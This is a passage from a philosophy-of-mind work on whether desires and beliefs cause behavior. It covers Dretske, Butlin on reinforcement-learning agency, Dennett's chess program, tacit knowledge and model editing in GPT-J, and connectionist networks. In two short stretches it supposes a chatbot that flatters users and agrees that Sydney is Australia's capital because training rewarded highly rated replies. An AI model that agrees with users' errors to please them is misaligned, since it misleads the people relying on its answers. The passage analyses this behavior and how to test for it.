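Networks trained in this way have largely removed the puzzle of how training could produce flexible roles. The adjustment to one weight depends on the values of many others, so a unit can learn to have different effects in different contexts. The trained robots that pursue a red ball will go around a blocked door even the first time it is blocked. Rupert's aim differs somewhat from Dretske's, since Rupert wants to explain the place of representations in cognitive science and leaves open whether everyday talk of beliefs and desires will survive there.

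### Whether the content comes too late

Ludwig thinks his most serious objection concerns timing. On Dretske's account, C represents the light only after C's indicating the light has led it to cause pressing. So by the time C represents anything, the link between C and pressing that the representation was supposed to explain is already in place. In the small network, w increased because the detector was on when the food arrived. The detector came to represent the light only as a result of that increase.

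Suppose a company hires Marta because she speaks French. Someone asks why it hired her and is told that she is the one it hired for her French. This is true, and even helpful, but she got the job because she speaks French, not because her French got her the job. Ludwig argues that "C causes M because C represents the light" has the same fault once we replace "represents" with Dretske's definition. We would be giving the fact that there is an explanation as the explanation itself. Dretske could avoid this by saying that C represents whatever it indicated in the past, but almost everything has indicated something, so almost everything would then be a representation.

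Dretske replied that contents work as pointers. When we mention what C represents, we direct attention to the earlier facts that really explain the wiring. The answer about Marta does this too, since the listener learns that her French mattered. Ludwig responds that a pointer is not a cause, and that we could cite the earlier facts instead. This seems a fair criticism of Dretske, who wanted reasons to be causally relevant. It would trouble Jackson and Pettit less, because they accepted that desires could explain actions without producing them.

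Ludwig directs these criticisms at belief and says that similar ones apply to desire, but the timing is different for desire. A pure desire for food is the tendency for links to form when food arrives. The rat had that tendency before it touched the lever, so the desire is early enough to help explain the link. But saying that the link formed when food arrived because the rat tends to form links when food arrives is not much better than explaining sleep by a dormitive virtue. The tendency also has a basis in the rat's brain, and Prior and colleagues would say that this basis, rather than the tendency, caused the link to form.

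### What did the structuring

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, ask which facts explain the wiring. They argue that Dretske would have to distinguish meanings much more finely than anyone ordinarily does, and that even then, facts about what a state indicates would be better candidates than facts about what it means. They then argue that the structuring causes are facts about which things occurred together, rather than facts about indication.

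The small network makes this last step plausible. Suppose its detector had been stuck at 1, and the light happened to be on for both presses. The detector would not have indicated the light, since it would have had the same value in the dark. But the rule uses only the value of x and the reward at each press, so w would still have gone from 0 to 0.50 to 0.88.

One reply is that indication explains the occurrences. Two matches between the detector and the light could easily be a coincidence, but the best explanation of 10,000 is that the detector reliably responds to the light. Similarly, when a loaded die lands on six, that throw wins the bet, and the loading explains why the die's owner keeps winning. Indication then has a real part in the explanation, though one step further back than Dretske put it.

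Other critics complained that Dretske had explained why states of one type cause movements of another type, when he should have explained how a desire matters on a particular occasion, such as when Nora reaches for the kettle at 8:15 this morning. In 2003 the philosopher Carrie Figdor tried to answer them. Dretske did not reduce behavior to the bodily movements it includes, and she argued that a similar non-reductive view of mental states would give their content a causal role in each particular movement. If this works, it answers the complaint, but it also makes the desire a second cause of something the neurons already cause, so Kim's argument applies again.

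Kim's argument applies to training too. As Ludwig points out, neurophysiology can explain how an animal came to have its wiring, just as it can explain how the wiring moves its limbs. When the food arrived, chemical events in the rat's brain were sufficient to strengthen the connection. If neurons exclude the desire as a cause today, they also excluded it during training.

Ludwig suggests that the two explanations need not compete if one depends systematically on the other. For example, his computer doesn't sink through his desk because the desk is solid, and also because electrical forces at the two surfaces keep them apart. These explanations are compatible because the desk's structure explains why it is solid. This is close to Kistler's view that a property of a whole object can be a cause even though its parts determine it. So the distinction between triggering and structuring causes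 gives desires a second thing to explain, but defending desires as causes requires a different argument.

### What reinforcement teaches a network

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's account to artificial neural networks and argues that it counts too much as action. One of his examples is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet assigned a probability to every category, and its weights were then adjusted to make the correct label more probable. In the trained network, some pattern of activations correlates with pictures of pandas, and it leads to the output "panda" because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions for action, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything when it labels a panda.

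Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output. DQN was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the feedback is a reward, in this case the change in the score. DQN's moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture did not affect which picture came next. As a result, DQN could learn to make a move that scored nothing but put it in a position to score.

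It did this with a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After an action, the method corrects the estimate by

reward + discount × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate.

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot in a hallway can press a button, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a ball worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0 and the discount is 0.9. For simplicity, the method here applies each correction in full, though real systems usually apply only part of it.

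The first time the robot opens the door, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, because the robot has not yet learned anything about the room beyond. It then reaches the ball, and its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Opening the door is now estimated at 9 and the button at 1, so the robot will choose the door from then on, although opening it has never earned a point.

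Butlin proposes that agents are systems whose outputs result from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an action has because of what it leads to. The robot opens the door because doing so has led to the ball. This is much closer to "it opened the door to get the ball" than anything we could say about AlexNet and the panda. The small network with one weight doesn't meet Butlin's condition either. It learns which presses bring food, but its presses don't affect when the light comes on, so learning to act for later rewards would not help it.

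Engineers call anything they train by reinforcement learning an "agent." *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* recommends the neutral word "policy" instead, so that nobody assumes from the name that the system pursues goals. Butlin does argue for agency, but his argument supports it only in a minimal sense. According to Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he argued in a later paper that a system can be an agent and represent its goals without having desires.

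Butlin's proposal depends on a system's history as well as its behavior. Suppose a developer records what the trained robot does in every situation and uses supervised learning to train a second robot to do the same. The second robot also opens the door and goes to the ball. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it was trained only to match the recorded moves, regardless of where they led. He said the same of language models that had only learned to predict the next word in human writing, since the model's guess during that training has no effect on the text that comes next. Developers often then train such models by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and this can supply the kind of history he requires.

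That history could also help explain why the chatbot agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose its developer had rewarded it for replies that users rated highly, and users gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them. The user's message triggered the agreement, and the ratings would explain why such messages led the chatbot to agree rather than correct the user. The developer could test this by training another copy with ratings from people who had checked the facts.

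Such a history doesn't by itself show what the chatbot wants. High ratings may have gone to replies that were agreeable, confident and short, just as the bird's bad experiences involved butterflies that were foul-tasting, orange and black. The developer can use a record of the rewards to decide which explanations to test, but she would still have to see what the chatbot does when agreeing with a user wouldn't earn a high rating.

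### The same weights by chance

Network 37, whose robot pursues a red ball, got its weights from training, which we can suppose was reinforcement learning. Now imagine that a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match those weights exactly. Nobody will ever see this happen with a large network. Copying a network is very common, but a copy doesn't have its weights by chance, because they result from the original's training.

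When the two networks run in the same kind of robot with their weights fixed, they respond identically to every input. If someone blocks a door, both take another route. Do both act from a desire to reach the ball?

On Stalnaker's dispositional theory, if either the trained network or the random network has desires, both do, because they have all the same dispositions. Butlin, by contrast, counts a trained network as an agent even after its weights stop changing, because training still explains its outputs. But he accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. The random network wouldn't be one at first either. It goes through the door that leads to the ball, but not because doors have led to balls in the past.

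On Dretske's account, both networks have a pure desire for the ball if they can still learn by the same rule and with the same rewards, because both then tend to form links when a movement brings them to the ball. But that desire helped produce the habit of going through doors only in the trained network. The random network does what would satisfy its desire, but not because of the desire. It is like Davidson's man who wants to lose weight but goes to the gym only to see his friends.

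This difference would shrink with experience. If a random number generator had set the one-weight network's weight to 0.88, the network would press with a probability of 0.71 when the light came on, and none of that would be due to reward. One rewarded press would raise the weight to 1.17 and the probability to 0.76. Reward would then explain the 0.05 increase, and after many more rewarded presses it would explain why the tendency was so strong.

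It is hard to believe that whether the robot acts from desire at this moment depends on which file its weights came from. This is hardest to believe of systems that plan. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system may be said to act for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to search through the results of possible actions. A duplicate of such a system, made by chance, would carry out the same search, compare the same results, and choose the door because its model predicted that the ball was behind it. The search would matter just as much to what the duplicate did, even though the duplicate had no past.

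It is more plausible that the two networks act from desire to the same extent, if at all, and that only one has a history that explains why. That history is still useful to people who can't work out from the weights what a network will do in a new house. If they know that training rewarded network 37 for reaching the ball in thousands of different rooms, they have good reason to expect it to look for the ball in the next one. They should expect very little of another network if they know only that it got its weights at random and has found the ball twice, unless they compare the two networks' weights and find that they match.

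## The chess program that wants its queen out early

The trained network and its chance duplicate have the same weights but different histories. By contrast, two chess programs can play the same moves while working quite differently inside. If someone says that both programs want the same thing, it is unclear whether "want" refers to something inside them or only describes how they play.

### A complaint about a rival program

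In *Brainstorms* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a chess program's designer criticizing a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who brings it out in the first few moves often wastes time moving it away from weaker pieces that attack it. The remark was useful, he writes, because an opponent could usually chase that program's queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

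Other information in the program was explicit. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes a definition Dennett gave later. Roughly, a system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical object that has a meaning, such as a formula, and a mechanism for reading that object. A chess program's record of where the pieces are fits this definition, because the program reads the record to work out which moves are legal.

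A chess program could bring its queen out early without an instruction to do so. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Dennett's example, and Chandler reports the mechanism Cummins had in mind. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first, but also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces can rarely attack anything but the queen can, so it tends to come out.

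Dennett told the story in a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor held that believing something means having a sentence in an inner code that plays the right role in your thinking. Dennett thought this couldn't be true of everything we believe. You have believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but you probably never thought about it until now, and it seems unlikely that your brain had already worked it out.

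Dennett also imagined a woman, Mary, and a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes match Mary's. Engineers then build another robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but gets its results by different computations. He held that if Mary believes something, so do Ruth and Sally, because attributing the belief to Sally predicts her actions just as well. Some philosophers now take the same approach to language models.

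Dennett concluded that talk of beliefs is probably related to the processes in people's heads no more directly than the designer's remark is to the processes in the chess program. He did not deny that brains contain representations, and he allowed that thinking might be impossible without them. But he pointed out that a computer program itself specifies a very complicated disposition. So he thought Fodor, who made fun of dispositional theories but relied on computers, was committed to something like Ryle's view.

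### Fodor's reply

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted the example as genuine. He agreed that the program actually operates on the principle that its queen should come out early. It doesn't merely have the potential to believe this, as you had the potential to think about zebras and overcoats.

He replied by distinguishing the rules a machine follows from the data it applies them to. Some rules have to be built in. If a computer's principles of operation were only written down, switching it on would do nothing, just as a blackboard with the principles written on it does nothing. The rule about the queen can therefore be implicit, but the positions on the board have to be represented explicitly, because the program computes by operating on those representations.

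Fodor's theory was about thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process, such as thinking "It's going to rain" and then "I'll go indoors". He counted these as the central cases and summed up his view as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He allowed that other cases could be beliefs in a looser sense, just as we rightly call the water in the Charles River water even though it isn't pure H2O. In the chess program, the thought that the queen should come out is never a step in a process, so the theory doesn't require a formula for it.

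This reply is consistent, but it gives up a lot. Fodor said that only occurrent attitudes, not dispositional ones, play a causal role in actual mental processes. On that view, Nora's standing wish to know what teas are available explains nothing until it becomes an active thought.

It is also unclear how the reply applies to a program's desire to win. A typical chess program scores each move it could make and plays the one with the highest score. The scores are explicit, but the rule "play the highest" can be built in, and nothing in the program has to mean "I want to win". Fodor could call the enormous score the program gives to checkmate an explicit representation of its goal. But then a small bonus for early queen moves would presumably be an explicit representation too, and whether a program had such a representation would depend on how its designer happened to write the code.

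A tendency can have a single cause that doesn't represent anything. A bent spring in a bathroom scale, for example, may make every reading two kilograms too high. The spring doesn't represent the error, but it explains all the wrong readings, and replacing it corrects them all. Similarly, one thing inside the chess program may explain all its early queen moves, or "it wants its queen out" may be a name for many tendencies with nothing in common except that they bring the queen out early.

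### Evans's two speakers

Philosophers of language had already faced this problem. Noam Chomsky proposed that people know the grammar of their language tacitly: its rules guide what they say even though they can't state them. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says. If the speaker can't tell us which set guides her, what could make it true that she is guided by one rather than another?

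Gareth Evans answered with a tiny language whose ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences, such as "Ann is tall". Suppose Olga has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, as a tourist learns phrases from a phrase book. She has 100 dispositions, one for each sentence. Pavel has learned the words instead, and his understanding rests on 20 states, one for each name and each predicate. Both understand all 100 sentences, so we can't distinguish them by testing their understanding.

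We can tell Olga and Pavel apart by what happens when they forget or learn something. If Olga forgets one thing she learned, she loses one sentence. If Pavel forgets the name "Ann", he loses all ten sentences about Ann. If he also forgets "is tall", he loses 19 sentences in all, because "Ann is tall" is one of the ten he had already lost. When the language gains an eleventh name, Olga has to learn ten more sentences, while Pavel has to learn one more word.

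Evans meant that a single state of Pavel's figures in the causal explanation of how he responds to all ten sentences about Ann. Martin Davies made this into a general test in 1990. A system tacitly knows a rule if a single state figures in the causal explanation of every transition (step from an input to an output) that the rule covers. By this test, Pavel tacitly knows the rule that "Ann" refers to Ann and Olga doesn't, although her behavior conforms to it.

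The test doesn't refute the impotence thesis. Prior and colleagues could say that Pavel's state is the basis of his disposition and that the basis, not the disposition, causes his responses. But they argued only that every disposition has a basis, and Evans's example shows that it matters how many bases there are. If one state explains all ten responses, someone who wants to identify the disposition with its basis can identify it with that state. If ten states explain them, the disposition is more like the poisonousness of Paterson's vial, which killed two drinkers with two different poisons.

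### Two programs with the same openings

Two chess programs could play the same moves in 400 openings, bringing the queen out early in every one. The table program stores the openings as 400 separate lines, each giving a position and the move to play. The mobility program chooses its moves without stored openings. It scores each possible move on a scale where a pawn is worth 1 point, and adds 0.1 points for every move its own pieces could make next.

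This bonus favors bringing the queen out. After both sides open by moving the king's pawn two squares, White's queen has 4 possible moves from its starting square. From h5, on the edge of the board, it has 13. The 9 extra moves are worth 0.9 points. Moving the king's-side knight to its usual square gives the knight only 2 extra moves, 5 instead of 3, and blocks the queen's path to h5.

Deleting one line from the table program changes how it plays in one opening and leaves its play in the other 399 the same. Changing the 0.1 in the mobility program to 0 keeps the queen at home in all 400. A single state therefore explains all the early queen moves in the mobility program, whereas each one in the table program has its own explanation.

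But the table program also has a routine that looks up the lines, and disabling it would change all 400 openings too. The routine still isn't the common cause we were looking for, because it would also have looked up lines that kept the queen at home if those had been stored. It explains why the program plays the stored moves, but not why those moves bring the queen out early.

The mobility bonus has a milder form of the same problem. It is a single cause, but "it wants its queen out early" misdescribes it, because the bonus also affects bishops and rooks, and does so throughout the game. The designer could check this by setting up positions in which the queen would have fewer moves after coming out, with everything else equal. A program that wanted its queen out would still bring it out, but the mobility program would not. "It wants room for its pieces" explains the same openings better.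 If Cummins was right about how the rival program might have worked, the designer's remark had a similar fault, since a preference for aggressive moves isn't specific to queens either.

The remark still helps an opponent prepare for any of the 400 openings, whichever program she faces. The difference between the programs matters in a 401st opening. The mobility program will probably bring its queen out there too, but the table program has no line for that opening, so nobody can predict its move from the other 400. Dennett could reply that two programs are equivalent only if they match everywhere, and that a table with a line for every possible position would deserve the same description as the mobility program. That may be so, but chess has far too many positions for anyone to build such a table. In practice, a program that behaves as if it had a goal in situations nobody prepared it for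 very likely uses some of the same internal machinery in all of them.

The table's history could also provide a common cause. Suppose a programmer made the table by copying down the mobility program's moves. The mobility bonus would then explain why all 400 lines contain queen moves, and Dretske would call it a structuring cause. The table program does not use the bonus when it plays, and setting the bonus to 0 in the original program would not change the table.

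### Where a language model keeps the Eiffel Tower

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) applies Davies's test to facts that language models seem to know. A model may complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". The model is like Olga if it has memorized the two sentences, and like Pavel if one process handles all such sentences. In the second case, Budding would credit it with tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

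Davies himself thought that networks like these would fail. For one process to handle every sentence about coffee, the sentences would have to share a feature that triggers it. But a network that spreads its representations over many units may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". (Other philosophers go further and argue that such networks have no separable beliefs or desires at all.) Budding replies that similarity is enough. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which can trigger the same process without being identical. This seems right, since a mechanism can respond in the same way to slightly different inputs.

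Whether a model has such a process is an empirical question. Budding's main evidence comes from experiments on GPT-J, an early language model, that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted the model's internal activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited the weights in those layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

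The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorized separate sentences, an edit aimed at one of them should have changed only that one. Budding describes a similar example, in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin generated text saying that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She concludes that there is compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She leaves open whether this is knowledge in any stronger sense, such as justified true belief.

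The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an edit can change many outputs at once even if they have no common cause. Suppose someone adds a rule to the table program that forbids queen moves before move ten. All 400 openings change, even though a separate line produced each one. The new rule overrides those lines, so the change doesn't show that the openings had a common cause. Setting the mobility bonus to 0 is better evidence because it removes something that was already there.

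Meng and colleagues meant to replace an existing association, not to add a rule on top of it. But when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the first step had located the fact. Budding takes this to mean that the method may not reliably find the common cause. She adds that a fact might be spread over several layers, and that the same units often take part in unrelated decisions, so an edit can have side effects. The experiments do make it unlikely that GPT-J had only memorized separate sentences, since it is hard to see how an edit made using one sentence could carry over to a new paraphrase unless the model handled both in a similar way. They give weaker evidence that the shared process is a single identifiable state.

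### From knowing to wanting

Fodor and Cummins took the remark about the chess program to describe a rule the program follows. Chandler thinks it describes a desire, and finds it clearer to say that the program wants its queen out early. He calls this a tacit desire. He says a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring about that outcome, and no inner state whose function is to activate that trait when it is needed. One of his examples is a fungus that forms a loop and strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against it. Chandler is willing to say that the fungus does this because it wants to eat the worm.

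This account is permissive enough to include the fungus, but it may not cover the chess program. Chandler assumes that someone designed the program to bring its queen out. But the remark was a criticism, and if the early queen moves were an accidental result of two other preferences, they had no function. The account would also give the table program and the mobility program the same tacit desire if their designers had the same aim, even though one program has 400 causes and the other has one.

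Chandler also argues that beliefs are never inner states and never cause behavior. Suppose an animal sinks when its pouch is full of lead and floats when it isn't. He points out that the full pouch is not the same thing as the tendency to sink. Prior and colleagues would agree. But someone who wants to know why the animal sank will learn more if there is one pouch to empty than if 400 bits of lead are scattered through its body.

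We have to change Davies's test to use it for desires. A rule about the Eiffel Tower covers a fairly definite set of transitions, from questions about where the tower is to the answer "Paris". A desire has no such set, since Nora's desire for tea can lead her to the kettle or to a café, depending on what she believes. We therefore have to look for one state that helps explain all these actions and combines with different beliefs to produce them.

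Evans drew a related distinction between tacit knowledge and belief. A rat that has been ill after eating a food may have a state that makes it avoid that food and does nothing else. A man who believes the food is poisonous can use his belief to stay healthy, or to poison somebody else. Pavel's knowledge of the word "Ann" is more like the rat's state, since he uses it only for language. So a state could pass Davies's test and still be nothing like a desire.

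The mobility bonus is more like a desire than the rat's state is. Suppose a fault makes both programs represent a diagonal as open when a pawn blocks it. The mobility program may move its queen to a square where it has hardly any room, just as Nora reached for the coffee tin because she believed it held tea. The table program will still play its stored move, as long as it recognizes the position. The bonus leads to different moves depending on how the program represents the board, which is much of what we expect of a desire. It is still a very limited desire, because the program can act on it only by moving chess pieces.

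Unlike facts about towers, desires can also outweigh one another. Suppose bringing the queen out would gain 9 moves, worth 0.9 points, but lose a pawn, worth 1 point. The mobility program leaves the queen at home, even though it still has the mobility bonus. If someone doubles the bonus to 0.2 points per move, the 9 moves are worth 1.8 points and the queen comes out. Watching what a system does is therefore not enough to find a desire that is usually outweighed. Someone has to strengthen that desire, or weaken the competing ones, and see whether the behavior changes in the expected direction.

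Finally, editing what a model knows about the Eiffel Tower shouldn't change what it knows about the Louvre, but a desire can properly affect almost everything a system does. A chess program's desire to win, for example, bears on every move. A researcher therefore can't reject a candidate desire just because changing it has effects on many topics. She has to check whether those effects all serve the same end, and whether the system's knowledge and abilities survive the change.

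The test is therefore quite demanding for the chatbot that agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose a researcher weakens one state, and the chatbot stops both flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes, but still answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital. To show that this common cause is a desire to please, she would also need to test the chatbot with a user it believes enjoys blunt criticism. If the same state now makes the chatbot more critical, "it wanted to please the user" is a good explanation, but if the state still makes it agree, she has found a habit of agreeing.

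## Two small networks and the question of which desire was active

If a single state lies behind all of a chatbot's flattery, that is some evidence that the chatbot has one desire rather than many separate habits. But people usually have several desires at once, and more than one can favor the same action. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe a woman named Alice who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both there. Perhaps both desires caused her to go. But perhaps only her desire to talk to the assistant did, even though her desire to send e-mail would have been enough on its own.

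Davidson used cases like this to argue that reasons are causes, whereas Ramsey and colleagues use theirs to question whether there are any desires. They argue that in some neural networks, nothing could make it true that one stored item was active on a given occasion and another was not. If our brains are like those networks, there is no fact about which desire caused Alice to go to her office.

Here many dispositions share one basis, so identifying Alice's two desires with that basis would not tell us which one caused her behavior. This worry is different from the impotence thesis.

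### One belief at a time

Ramsey and colleagues think common sense is committed to what they call propositional modularity, the view that beliefs and desires are separate states that each have a meaning and can each play their own part in causing other mental states and behavior.

They give two kinds of evidence for the commitment. First, people talk of gaining or losing beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, people expect an answer when they ask which belief was active. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could show him that the butler is lying, but he may have reached that conclusion only by thinking about the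 train, even if he had known about the hotel for months.

The point about Henry needs qualifying, because people often lose beliefs in clusters. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Desires come in clusters too. If Alice no longer wants to send e-mail, she probably no longer wants to find a computer. So common sense implies at most something like modularity, which is enough for the argument.

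Many older models of memory fit the commitment well. In one kind, each remembered fact has its own node in a diagram, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A psychologist can erase one node without changing the others and check which nodes a particular search activated.

### Sixteen sentences in four hidden units

To show how a network could be different, Ramsey and colleagues built one that judges whether sentences are true. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units, and 1 output unit. Each sentence is entered as 16 ones and zeros. The first eight represent the animal and the last eight represent what it supposedly has. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

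If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is typical, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases, which are constants that units add to their sums. These 73 numbers together encode all 16 answers. When the network classifies "Dogs have fur" as true, it uses many of them, and it also uses most of those to classify other sentences. The authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence played a causal role.

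They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a model with one node per fact, the addition would be one new node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences is identifiable as the belief about fish eggs. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different almost everywhere, even if they learn the same sentences. A more informative test would be to train Network A a little further on "Fish have eggs" and record which weights change.

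Part of the overlap also comes from the choice of input code. The code for "legs" turns on every unit that the code for "scales" or "fins" turns on, and no others. Any weight used for "legs" is therefore also used for "scales" or "fins", regardless of training.

Fodor suggested a further argument to them. We ordinarily treat everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike, and we use that likeness to make predictions. Networks A and B both store this information, and countless others could too, but these networks may share nothing that we can describe in terms of weights and units. This is multiple realization again, and it isn't decisive. The hundred robots that steer toward a red ball have no weights in common either, but someone who knows their goal can predict where all of them will go.

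Network A did learn something more general than 16 separate answers. Its training included neither "Cats have legs" nor "Cats have scales", yet it accepted the first and rejected the second. Its answer about cats' legs must have come from what it learned from other sentences. Retraining it without "Dogs have legs" would show whether it would still accept "Cats have legs". This would test whether training on the sentence about dogs was a structuring cause, in Dretske's sense, of the answer about cats, even though no weight belongs to that sentence.

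The bigger limitation is that Network A never draws a conclusion from two things it believes. It only accepts or rejects the sentences it is given. So Clouseau's case hardly applies to it, and Alice's doesn't apply at all, because the network has no desires. The authors say that their argument extends straightforwardly from beliefs to desires. To test that, we need a network in which two desires can favor the same action.

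They claim only that if human memory works like Network A, and if such networks are models of thinking itself and not just of the brain tissue underneath, then common sense is in serious trouble. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work that way.

### A disposition for each belief

Critics told Ramsey and colleagues that the network might store its sentences separately after all, in some way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could find it by looking, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the rest of the document intact.

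The authors conceded that a network might contain a hidden encoding of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They thought critics had to show that such an encoding was likely, which was reasonable in 1990. The concession matters more now because researchers have developed methods for finding them in trained networks.

Some critics suggested that a belief might be the distinct pattern of values that each sentence produces in the network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than these patterns. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has the pattern for a sentence only while it is processing that sentence. It can also have only one pattern at a time, whereas people have a great many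 beliefs at once.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the belief is the disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is disposed to arrive at 21, 75, 73 and 12 whenever it receives "Dogs have fur", and it has this disposition even when it is idle, just as a sugar cube is soluble even in a dry cupboard. This would also give a natural account of the difference between standing and occurrent beliefs, with the disposition as the standing belief and the pattern as the occurrent one.

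Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last, but denied that they are separately active. Suppose the network reacts to one sentence and is also disposed to react in certain ways to a second and a third. Ramsey and colleagues saw no clear meaning in the claim that those further dispositions helped produce its reaction to the first sentence, or in the claim that they didn't. Nor could they see how the disposition for the second sentence might help on one occasion and the disposition for the third on another, as Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can. They said the disposition that produces one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition that produces another.

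This reply seems half right. Even when two dispositions share a basis, it can make sense to ask which one was manifested. The same free electrons make an aluminum ladder conductive and opaque, but when the ladder gives someone a shock, it manifests its conductivity, not its opacity. Similarly, if nobody has given Network A the sentence "Cats have fur", nothing has triggered its disposition to react to that sentence.

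The other half is a better objection. Clouseau's belief about the hotel must be able to help him reach a conclusion about the butler, and a disposition that only the sentence "The hotel is closed" can trigger is too narrow for that. Stalnaker's dispositions are broader, since a desire on his account shows itself in whatever the agent believes will satisfy it. But that brings back Alice's problem and makes it harder. Conductivity and opacity have different manifestations, so it is easy to tell which one was responsible for the shock, but Alice's two desires have the same manifestation, a trip to the office. To tell them apart, we would have to look at what triggered the trip, such as remembering an unanswered message, or at what happened inside her between the trigger and the trip.

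Block and Jackson were also unlikely to defend dispositions as causes. Block had asked what reason there was to think that dormitivity causes sleep, and Jackson had argued that dispositions cause nothing. They could have accepted that beliefs are dispositions without agreeing that beliefs have to be separately active.

### Whether a cause has to be a separate part

Egan accepts that no separate part of such a network represents each belief, but denies it follows that the representation of a particular belief has no causal role. To reach that conclusion, Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that only a separate part can be a cause, or that representations spread over many units do nothing, and they argue for neither. Clapin (1991) makes a similar complaint in *Connectionism isn't magic*. He thinks that even if we fail to find symbols in a network, we can still explain thought by beliefs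 and desires, and that this style of network can supplement such explanations.

Egan adds that a cause at one level of description may look like an arbitrary jumble at a lower one. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anemia, which she thinks is unlikely to correspond to any structure that matters in biochemistry. The example is a poor fit, since the disease comes from a change to a single letter of DNA, which is a very local cause. The boiling water in Jackson and Pettit's flask is a better example, since the boiling can't be identified with any particular group of molecules.

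She also thinks standing and occurrent beliefs don't need the same account. A network's weights and training history could explain its standing beliefs, and its current activations could explain which of them are occurrent. This seems a good answer to the point about kangaroos. She notes that theories on which we think in an inner code don't have a uniform account either, because a person can't store a separate formula for everything they believe.

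Her positive view, which she calls minimalism, is that people ordinarily take beliefs and desires to be inner causes without assuming anything about what they are made of. By the age of six or seven, children can explain what other people do by what those people want, and there is no evidence that children this age have any views about how the mind is built. Minimalism still requires more than the right behavior. If Martians were moving a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot might behave just like a person, but its own desires wouldn't be causing the behavior.

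Bogdan's *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* presents a related argument as a dilemma. Propositional modularity might mean only that something in the head gives rise to states we can describe as separate beliefs and desires. Common sense may well include that assumption, but no discovery about networks could refute it. Propositional modularity might instead mean that the machinery itself divides into parts that match those beliefs and desires. Discoveries about networks could refute this claim, but it was never part of common sense. We can say that David believes the sand is hot whether he is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that all three have the same machinery.

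Egan and Bogdan are right that nobody needs a theory of the brain to explain Alice's trip. But her case requires slightly more than the weak half of the dilemma. If she went only to see the assistant, something in her must have been different than if she had gone only for the e-mail. The same parts could have been active in both cases, but in different ways.

In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, Tim van Gelder accepts that such networks contain no separate states that could be beliefs, but he considers it much more plausible that philosophers were wrong about what beliefs are than that nobody has any. If the brain is a network of this kind, beliefs aren't inner causes. They may be dispositions to behave, as Ryle thought, or states that we attribute to a whole person to predict what she will do, as in Dennett's theory. Van Gelder compares the mind to an economy, which includes factories, consumers,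 rules and exchanges, and cognitive science to a study of only the factories.

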